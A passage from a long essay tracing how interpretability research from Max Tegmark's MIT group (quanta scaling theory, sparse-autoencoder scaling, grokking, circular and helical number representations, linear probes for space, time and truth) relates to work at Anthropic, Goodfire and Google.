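Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that the theory's most vulnerable assumption was that everything a network learns is discrete. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved at several sizes instead of making one jump. The theory can explain this if those predictions depend on many quanta that each help a little. They called such predictions *polygenic*, after traits that depend on many genes.

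This explanation makes the theory harder to refute, because if a prediction can depend on any number of quanta, the theory can fit almost any smooth curve. The team acknowledged that it might be simpler to treat scaling as smooth at every level. Even the sudden improvements they found in some tokens could have been noise, because they had not compared several training runs at each size. They suggested averaging the loss over many runs at each size. If the average still drops sharply, the jump is probably real.

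Two of the theory's simplifications are also doubtful. It treats quanta as independent, but some skills presumably build on others, so a network might have to learn a rare skill before a common one. And it treats parameters and data as separate limits, but in practice a larger network learns more from the same data.

Still, if quanta exist, researchers could forecast when a model will acquire an ability by estimating how often that ability helps to predict text. They could also understand a network by listing its quanta.

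### How a sparse autoencoder spends its dictionary

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, similarly asked whether a larger SAE dictionary reveals more of what a model represents or whether the extra items are wasted. An SAE's dictionary has a fixed number of items, called latents, and researchers have built SAEs with millions of them.

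The paper treats training as a problem of allocating latents among features. Suppose feature i appears in a share pᵢ of inputs, and the SAE uses nᵢ latents to represent it. The average loss is then the sum, over all features, of pᵢ × Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on feature i. This loss includes both the error in reconstructing the activation and a penalty for using latents. An ideal SAE divides its N latents to minimize this sum.

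The three researchers assumed for this analysis that each latent serves a single feature and that different features have perpendicular directions. They acknowledged that real networks violate both assumptions. The second assumption also leaves out superposition, which SAEs were invented to undo.

If every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each. With N latents, the best plan is to give one to each of the N most common features. If the frequencies follow the same power law as before, the loss falls as N^−α. This is the quanta theory with features in place of quanta and latents in place of parameters.

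Feature manifolds change the result. Suppose a feature consists of points on a circle. A few latents can represent all the points, but an SAE can lower its loss slightly by adding more latents, each covering a shorter arc. In an experiment, small SAEs trained on a circle used dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. If the circle appears in half of all inputs and an extra latent reduces the loss on it by 0.01, the average loss falls by 0.005. Using that latent for a new feature that appears once in 1,000 inputs might reduce the average loss by 0.001 at most. The SAE therefore lowers its loss more by dividing the circle more finely, though a researcher would learn more from the new feature.

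The paper then assumes that the loss on every feature falls as n^−β. A small β means that a manifold keeps absorbing latents with only slowly diminishing returns. At the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the average loss by the same amount wherever the SAE put it. It follows that nᵢ is proportional to i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β). When γ is greater than 1, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents no matter how large the SAE becomes. The outcome depends on which of α and β is larger:

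| | α smaller than β | β smaller than α |
|---|---|---|
| Main use of extra latents | Finding new features | Dividing common manifolds more finely |
| Number of features found | Proportional to N | Proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Loss | Proportional to N^−α | Proportional to N^−β |

When β is smaller than α, the number of features found per latent falls towards zero as the SAE grows. A single manifold can be enough to greatly reduce the number of features found. In a simulation with α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

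Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs are in this situation, because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of most manifolds. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 by measuring how quickly the frequency of latents falls with rank in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released. But the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and under their formula the slope should equal −(1+α). That would make α negative, which the theory does not allow, so this estimate is hard to use. As a more speculative alternative, they used the scaling exponents of language models, which range from 0.07 to 0.34.

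To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, which is below even the lowest estimate of α. The harm this does depends heavily on α. If α is 0.07, the formula implies that increasing the number of latents tenfold would increase the number of features found 9.6-fold, which is hardly a problem. If α is 0.34, the increase would be about sixfold.

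But a hollow sphere represents a feature that always appears with the same strength, and real features vary. When the researchers added such variation, additional latents stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension, so a circle would use about four. The researchers thought this was probably the best argument that manifolds do little harm.

They also looked for signs of the problem in existing SAEs. If many latents divide up one manifold, their directions should be almost the same. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, only a small number of latents had such a close neighbour. In one SAE they examined further, these neighbours stayed inactive across more than 250 million tokens of text, so they were not helping to divide up a manifold. An SAE for Inception-v1, an image model, had many more near-identical latents, but some of them may simply have been duplicates. Overall, the evidence from language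 models is mildly reassuring.

### Grokking

The group's other well-known work with toy models was on grokking, the long delay between memorising training examples and answering new ones correctly. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to add. It represented each number as a list of adjustable values, added the two lists, and passed the result to a second part that produced the answer. The network could answer new questions once the lists lay evenly spaced along a line. On such a line, 5 and 9 have the same sum as 6 and 8, so a network that has seen 6 + 8 = 14 can also answer 5 + 9. The group described how the lists move into position with a simplified equation that treats them as interacting particles. It predicted that the network needs about 40% of all possible sums in its training set, and experiments showed a sharp change at about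 that point. The group also mapped which training settings led to fast learning, grokking, memorisation or complete failure, and concluded that grokking is largely a result of poorly chosen settings. They then produced grokking on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which suggested that it was not limited to arithmetic.

Other academics have used and criticised this work. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) discusses a related theory in which training slowly moves a network's weights into a "Goldilocks zone" where the network answers new questions correctly. It calls the mechanism plausible but the requirement that the zone be spherical too strict. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites two of the group's later papers on the subject.

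### Which way the ideas travelled

The best-known example of a toy model at a company suggests that company researchers didn't learn to use them from Tegmark's group. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network at Anthropic that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This directly demonstrated superposition in a network where the researchers knew every feature in advance.

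"Toy Models of Superposition" came out in September 2022, six months before the quanta theory and four months after the MIT group first posted its grokking paper. None of its 57 references is to a paper by Tegmark's group. When Elhage and colleagues discuss grokking, they cite the researchers who discovered it and an analysis by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum. They also draw heavily on physics, describing phase changes and jumps between "energy levels" and making a comparison with the fractional quantum Hall effect. Researchers at Anthropic therefore developed the habit of treating networks as physical systems without any documented help from Tegmark's students.

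Elhage and colleagues anticipated part of the quanta theory. In their toy networks, the loss dropped suddenly whenever features changed their arrangement. They suspected that smooth improvement in larger models was made up of many such small jumps. They did not derive a scaling law from this, and they were much less sure that their findings about learning would carry over to real networks than they were about superposition.

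The influences that the MIT researchers acknowledged ran mostly in the other direction. Michaud and colleagues wrote that two earlier works had strongly influenced the quanta theory. One was a paper by Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic, which found that language models acquire a copying mechanism in a sudden transition. The other, which they called especially important, was by Nanda and others, who suggested that such transitions might be everywhere. They also thanked Nanda for helpful conversations. The revised version of the grokking paper cites Nanda and Lieberum's analysis and the Anthropic paper, and describes the Anthropic paper as sharing its aim of linking a network's small-scale workings to its overall performance.

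The MIT work was still original. Liu and colleagues were working on grokking at about the same time as Nanda, and the derivation of the scaling law added something new to the idea of sudden transitions.

The Goodfire paper is better evidence of influence, since it names the quanta theory as its model for simple features. But it also had other sources. Michaud and colleagues adapted the mathematics for manifolds, with little change, from a 2024 paper by Ari Brill. McGrath had already worked with toy models at DeepMind in 2022, when he repeated some of the Anthropic experiments and found an exact solution for two features compressed into one number. Of the paper's 35 references, three are to work by Tegmark's group and 11 are to Anthropic's series of interpretability articles. Two of the three MIT papers have Engels as first author, and one of those describes features with several dimensions,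 such as circles.

Goodfire lists the work by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath as fundamental research on its website. The paper gave the company a way to think about a possible flaw in SAEs, but not a better method of training them. It is a clear but small example of transfer, since it consists of one short paper.

Other researchers have continued to use Anthropic's toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a toy model of superposition with 1,000 features to study scaling, the subject of the quanta theory. In its experiments, the network represented common features better than rare ones, and most features were either well represented or hardly represented. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the Anthropic design but makes all features equally important.

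Another of the MIT group's ambitions has had less visible influence on the company work described here. Michaud and colleagues hoped that researchers could one day translate quanta into something like computer code and run the code instead of the network. The group pursued this in Michaud's 2024 paper, *Opening the AI Black Box*, and has also designed networks meant to be easier to read. The Goodfire paper cites neither line of work. A paper about SAEs had little reason to mention them, so it is unclear whether company teams tried these ideas and dropped them or never took them up.

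## Curved features: from clock arithmetic to how Claude counts characters

In the MIT group's work on grokking, a small network learned ordinary addition by spacing the numbers evenly along a line. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Networks that learn such sums often arrange the numbers in a circle. Members of the MIT group later found circles and spirals in large language models. In 2025, a team at Anthropic that included Wes Gurnee showed how one of the company's models uses a similar curve to track the length of a line of text.

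### Two ways to add on a clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one small transformer adds numbers by placing them on a circle, a method later named the *clock algorithm*. The transformer represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. With 12 numbers spaced 30° apart, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1.

The network does not store angles directly. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle as a pair of coordinates, and adding two angles x and y then requires multiplication:

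cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 10 and 3, the pairs are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), and the formulas give (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°. Most of a network is bad at multiplying two of its own values together. *Attention*, the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another, is the exception because it can scale what it moves by a number that also depends on the input.

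A network whose attention cannot do this can still learn modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers on addition modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the input. The second network learned to add by a method they called the *pizza algorithm*.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°, half the angle of the answer. The sum 11 + 2 also equals 1, and its midpoint, (0.68, 0.18), lies at 15° too. The midpoint for 5 + 8 is on the opposite side, at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, the same angle as 30°. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to find which pair of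 opposite slices contains the midpoint. It can do that with absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but some come close. The network got around this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. With only one circle left in place, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%.

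The two methods make different predictions about the score that a network gives to each possible answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the clock score is cos(w(a + b − c)). The pizza score is the same expression multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. A pizza network should therefore be less confident when its two inputs are far apart on the circle. It should also respond in the same way to a small change in either input, because only their average matters. Zhong and colleagues turned both predictions into measurements:

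| Measurement | Normal attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the responses to changes in the two inputs | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance (near 0 if the gap between the inputs determines confidence, near 1 if it has no effect) | 0.85 | 0.17 |

After isolating single circles in the constant-attention network, they found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, against 75% for the clock formula. They also trained networks with attention between constant and normal. These switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention approached normal, and wider networks switched later. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circles, and the rest used lines or more complicated curves that the team left for future study.

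Other researchers now dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the two original networks and trained 703 new ones of each design. In both designs, the values entering the first layer of neurons formed a filled disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argued that clock and pizza neurons carry out the same approximate procedure, based on a theorem about recovering a number from its remainders.

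The networks that Zhong and colleagues compared did behave differently on their two measurements, so the disagreement is about whether those differences mean the networks use separate algorithms. Both sides agree that the networks start by placing the numbers on circles.

### Weekdays and months

A circle in a network trained only on clock arithmetic is perhaps unsurprising. It was less obvious that a model trained on ordinary text would have one, because many researchers expected such models to represent each feature along a single direction, an idea called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues' paper on toy models with popularising the term in machine learning.

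In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the hypothesis into two claims. They challenged the claim that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line, but not the claim that an activation is a sum of a few features.

To do so, they needed a way to tell a truly two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones side by side. They called a feature f *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

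- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example, since knowing one may reveal little about the other.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and in one of them b is constant. The breed of a dog is an example, because a dog that is a poodle is not also a beagle.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation or shift can split it in either way. One example is a point that can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1. If its horizontal coordinate is 1, its vertical coordinate must be 0, so the two are not independent, and rotating the circle does not make them so. Real data rarely fit the definition exactly, so the team used two scores that measure how close a feature is to being reducible.

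The team searched for candidates with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE should cover a circle with many dictionary items that point in similar directions, so the team grouped similar items and examined each group. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the groups for weekdays, years of the 20th century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the combined score. Each of the three contained a circle with its members in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for weekdays and months.

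The team then gave the models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday:

| Model | Weekdays, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would give about 7 correct answers for days and 12 for months, so GPT-2 had the circles but could not use them to do the arithmetic.

To test whether the two better models used their circles, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the circle in the activation for a day such as "Monday". They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. They also tried positions that no weekday occupies, including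 points well inside the circle. Mistral's answers followed the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

Points on the circle could also fall between the days. When the text mentioned "very early on Monday", the point moved towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

This is good evidence that the models use some two-dimensional features, but weak evidence that such features are common. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret and did not know why. Their search might have missed some, they might have failed to recognise others, or few might exist.

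### Adding on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the same kind of structure in ordinary addition. They gave three open models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They found that GPT-J's representation of a number combines a steady trend as the number grows with patterns that repeat. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring. Their helix has one line and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They modelled the activation for a number a as a matrix multiplied by nine values: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the four periods T.

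For 27 + 35, the circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, where 7 + 5 wraps around to 2. The circle with period 2 tracks whether a number is odd or even, and since 27 and 35 are both odd, their sum is even. The circle with period 100 gives the rough size. Together, the circles give the answer, 62.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with *activation patching*, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They took the activation for the first number in one sum, inserted it into a run with a different first number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. Then they repeated this with simplified versions of the activation. One was the helix. Another kept the nine directions in which the activations varied most, with no assumption about shape. The last was a polynomial with the same number of terms. The best results in GPT-J were:

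| Task | Full activation | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the full activation. For multiplication by 1.5, it had only 66%. The nine main directions had a larger effect than the helix for both this task and division by 5, so the representation of numbers probably contains something the helix leaves out.

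They then traced the sum through GPT-J. Each attention layer has several *heads*, which separately move information between tokens. A few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The model needed only 1% of the neurons to get 80% of the sums right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with values calculated from the helix, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

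They concluded that the models use the clock algorithm. They suspected that neurons combine the two helices with the trigonometric formulas above, but they could not find this calculation in the model. That missing step matters most for their conclusion, because the clock and pizza algorithms both start with circles and differ in how they combine them. The evidence for the helix is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the clock algorithm.

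Llama 3.1 8B also relied less on the helix for a + b than the other models did, perhaps because its neurons work differently. A model that reads numbers one digit at a time, as Gemma 2 9B does, needs another method to combine the digits.

### When to start a new line

Much of the text that language models learn from has a fixed line width. To predict where the next line break belongs, a model has to compute the current line's length, the maximum line length, and whether the next word will fit. But its input consists of tokens, which aren't labeled with their length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explained how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

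In their main example, the unstated limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", it fits, bringing the line to 46 characters. If it is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so Haiku starts a new one. The team also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line of a passage.

To count the characters in a line, Claude uses attention heads in its first two layers that attend to the last line break. Roughly speaking, each head multiplies the number of tokens since the break by four, the average number of characters in a token, and then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Each head's estimate is crude, but five heads in the first layer together explain 93% of the variation in the character count, and 11 heads across both layers explain 97%.

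**Storing the count.** Haiku's average activations for the 150 possible counts form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, although a linear probe can still read the count almost perfectly. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in these averages. The team also found ten features, each active over part of the curve. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so a count of 50 activates both.

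A curve that bends back and forth through six dimensions lets the model keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. A straight line would require enormous activations for the longest lines of text to keep 150 counts far enough apart, whereas giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

**Comparing the count with the limit.** Haiku stores the width of earlier lines on the line-break tokens, along a similar curve. An attention head compares a vector computed from the current token with vectors computed from earlier ones, and reads most from the tokens that match best. Some heads, which the team called *boundary heads*, rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count matches a slightly larger width. For example, a count in the mid-40s might match a width of 50. The head then reads strongly from the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

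This rotation raised the cosine similarity between matching counts and widths from at most about 0.25 to almost 1, where 1 means the same direction. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Haiku uses several boundary heads with different offsets, because one head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

In its late layers, Claude represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that do not. On real text, this boundary ranked a place where a line should break above one where it should not 91% of the time.

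Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses these curves. When they removed the dimensions that hold the count, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They could also change whether Haiku started a new line by replacing the count of 42 in the main example with other counts, using only the six dimensions. A similar swap worked for the number of characters left.

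They also designed a visual illusion using "@@", a marker in listings of code changes that some of the counting heads also respond to. Inserting it into the aluminum example, without changing the line length, diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive ones tended to come from code, and pairs that diverted more attention tended to change the prediction more.

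The swaps are the most convincing of these tests, because they changed the answer in a predictable way. But every value the team inserted came from the curve, so the swaps do not show how much its exact shape matters. The team also did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or what it does when the next word consists of several tokens.

A follow-up by other researchers, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, reported that some SAE features in open models also rise and fall with position in the line. Automatically written descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting. The follow-up also found that model size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

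### What Anthropic took from MIT

Gurnee connects the two groups directly. He was the fourth of five authors on the paper about weekdays, and at Anthropic he was one of three core contributors to the paper on counting.

The Anthropic paper cites the MIT group's weekday paper when it introduces curved features, and Kantamneni and Tegmark when it describes helices. Eight of its 79 references are to papers Tegmark co-wrote, whereas Anthropic's 2022 paper on toy models cited none.

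A separate footnote covers Michaud's contribution. When he and his colleagues searched the smallest Pythia model for quanta, one of the 400 largest clusters they found consisted of line-break predictions in fixed-width text. They had found the behaviour, but not the mechanism behind it, two years before the Anthropic paper. Michaud also commented on a draft of that paper. Gurnee and colleagues do not say that his cluster gave them the idea for the project, so the overlap may be a coincidence they noticed later.

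Anthropic also had sources outside Tegmark's group. Chris Olah and Joshua Batson, who both worked on the counting paper, published a toy model of feature manifolds in May 2023, a year before the weekday paper appeared. It predicted the kind of ripples that Haiku's curve has. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic researchers had speculated about feature manifolds before them. The work that the counting paper calls "perhaps most relevant" is a 2025 theory of these curves by Alexander Modell and two co-authors.

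The method was mostly Anthropic's as well. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching, but failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They made progress using a dictionary of ten million features, produced by a relative of the SAE that Anthropic had developed, and the company's method for tracing how features affect one another.

Anthropic researchers suggested that such curves might exist, MIT students found some that language models use, and a team at Anthropic led partly by one of those students then explained a whole calculation. I would not call this a simple transfer from a university to a company, but MIT has a much better claim to influence here than it has for toy models.

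### How common are curves?

Single directions still describe many features well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the strongest form of the linear hypothesis is almost certainly false for transformers. But it lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the features that researchers have predicted, and often changed, using a single direction for each. Even Gurnee and colleagues used ordinary, uncurved features for the parts of Haiku's calculation that depend on word meaning.

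*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store and read out linearly can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, so a model doesn't need curved features just to save space.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) poses a more direct challenge by showing that a circle of months can appear when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional. A circle in a plot is thus not enough to refute the linear hypothesis. This weakens the evidence from plots more than the evidence from interventions, because a model could still calculate with a circle that began as a by-product of compression. The paper also found signs that some features store coordinates, such as a sine or cosine, which do not fit the usual linear account.

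Part of the disagreement is about wording, since researchers have not settled on one statement of the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat plane. They object only to the claim that one dimension is always enough to represent a feature.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that curves should be a basic unit of interpretability. The team, led from Goodfire, found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved an activation from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly. But they chose concepts that vary continuously, so their results do not show what share of all features are curved.

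In the same study, the five types of SAE that the team trained spread each curve over many partly redundant dictionary items, each active on only part of the curve, so someone who inspects one item at a time could easily miss it. Ideally, an SAE would represent the weekday circle with a small group of items that it uses for every day. At Goodfire, Michaud studied a different problem, in which a larger SAE might use its extra items on common curves. Gurnee and colleagues saw no sign of that problem in the counting features.

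Bhalla and colleagues also tested ways to regroup the dictionary items that together represent a curved feature. Grouping items that point in similar directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to recover the groups for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping items by whether they tend to switch on together, or to exclude each other, worked better. The test used only three items per concept, but it suggests one reason why the MIT search found so few curves. For the new search, the team used the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnets. The search recovered several known curves and found one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

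## Linear probes: from maps inside Llama to monitors on Gemini

Linear probes, which Gurnee's team at Anthropic used to read Haiku's character count, take little compute and are often accurate. Probing has come closer to everyday use than any other method that Tegmark's students worked on. Google now runs probes on prompts that people send to Gemini, and part of their design comes from a paper led by two of the students.

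Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes at the University of Montreal in 2016, a year before the earliest machine-learning paper in Tegmark's catalogue.

### One neuron at a time

An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so even a perfect score shows little about where in the layer the information is. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues limited the probe to k neurons, or only the single best one when k = 1. They looked for more than 100 features, such as a text's language or a person's occupation, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

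In early layers, combinations of neurons represented phrases such as "social security", and each of these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, as superposition predicts. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single broad property, such as whether the text was Python code. In larger models, features were concentrated in fewer neurons on average, but some split into finer features and many did not change.

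The choice of examples can easily mislead researchers in this kind of study. A probe trained to tell politicians from other people may find a neuron for anything political, while one trained to tell politicians from random words may find a neuron for people in general. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommended following up on any neuron that a probe picked out.

This paper probably came from Gurnee's MATS project with Nanda. Bertsimas was the last author, and Tegmark was not an author. So Gurnee already knew how to use probes when he wrote his first paper with Tegmark five months later.

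### A map of the world

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether a language model represents where places are and when things happened. They entered names into Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They then trained probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations.

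The probes used ridge regression. If each row of a matrix A is the activation for one name, and each row of Y holds the true coordinates, the probe's weights are

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. That matters because a probe on the largest model has 8,192 weights for each coordinate. The results below are for names left out of the probes' training data. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

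| Names | Number | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

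Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, and they did worse on New York. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude also made little difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, which surprised the two researchers.

A linear probe can produce a good map from Llama's activations even if Llama has no map itself. Suppose the model only records which country a place is in. The probe could give the "in France" feature a weight of 46 and the "in Kenya" feature a weight of 0, which would place every French town at latitude 46 and every Kenyan town on the equator. The result would look like a map, even though the probe had learned where the countries are from the researcher's labels.

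To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data that left out one country, then tested them on places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes usually placed the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. For New York, with one borough left out, the error was 0.433, which is close to guessing. The error rose much less for dates, from 0.115 to only 0.119 for historical figures when a century was left out.

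The two researchers considered this weak evidence that the model itself has spatial coordinates. I think they are right about places, but that the evidence for dates is stronger.

### Does the model use what a probe reads?

Even if the coordinates are really there, the model may never use them, since they could be a by-product of another calculation. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged this and looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found some that tracked place or date without any training on the labels. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they set one release-date neuron's activation to different values while the model completed sentences such as one saying that a song "was written in 19". Changing this neuron alone could change the decade that the model predicted.

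Marks, then at Northeastern University, and Tegmark made such interventions central to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). They wanted to know whether Llama 2 represents truth along the same direction for every topic, so they wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam".

Their probe starts from the difference in means. If μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones, then

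θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θᵀx)

where x is a new activation, with the overall average subtracted, and σ turns the score into a probability. They called this a *mass-mean probe*.

The usual alternative, logistic regression, adjusts the direction to separate the training examples as well as possible, but this can give the wrong direction for changing the model's behaviour. Suppose true statements have activations (1 + t, t) and false ones (−1 + t, t), where t averages zero and measures something unrelated, such as how formal the wording is. The difference in means is (2, 0), and adding it to any false statement gives the matching true one. Logistic regression would choose the direction (1, −1), which classifies perfectly because the first number minus the second is always 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. But adding (1, −1) to a false statement gives (t, t − 1), which is a true statement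 with less formal wording, so the intervention changes formality as well as truth.

The mass-mean probe has the opposite weakness, because it can misclassify. A false statement with t = 2 has the activation (1, 2), which looks true along (2, 0). When the new statements are of the same kind as the training examples, a correction fixes this:

p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Σ measures how the numbers vary together within the true and false groups. The corrected probe is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

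A probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting likelihood, because true sentences are often also likely and a language model represents likelihood. Negation helps to separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. Across the negated Spanish translations, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.89. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained only to recognise likely text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. This is good evidence of a shared truth direction, since the two topics have almost nothing in common.

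To test whether θ causally affects the model's answers, Marks and Tegmark showed the model two labelled examples and a new Spanish translation, and asked whether the translation was true. They then added θ to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones. They measured the effect using the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If this difference averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding θ raises the average for false ones to 0.5, the effect is (0.5 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.79. An effect of 1 means that, after the intervention, the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.

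| Training statements | Probe | 13 billion, false to true | 13 billion, true to false | 70 billion, false to true | 70 billion, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
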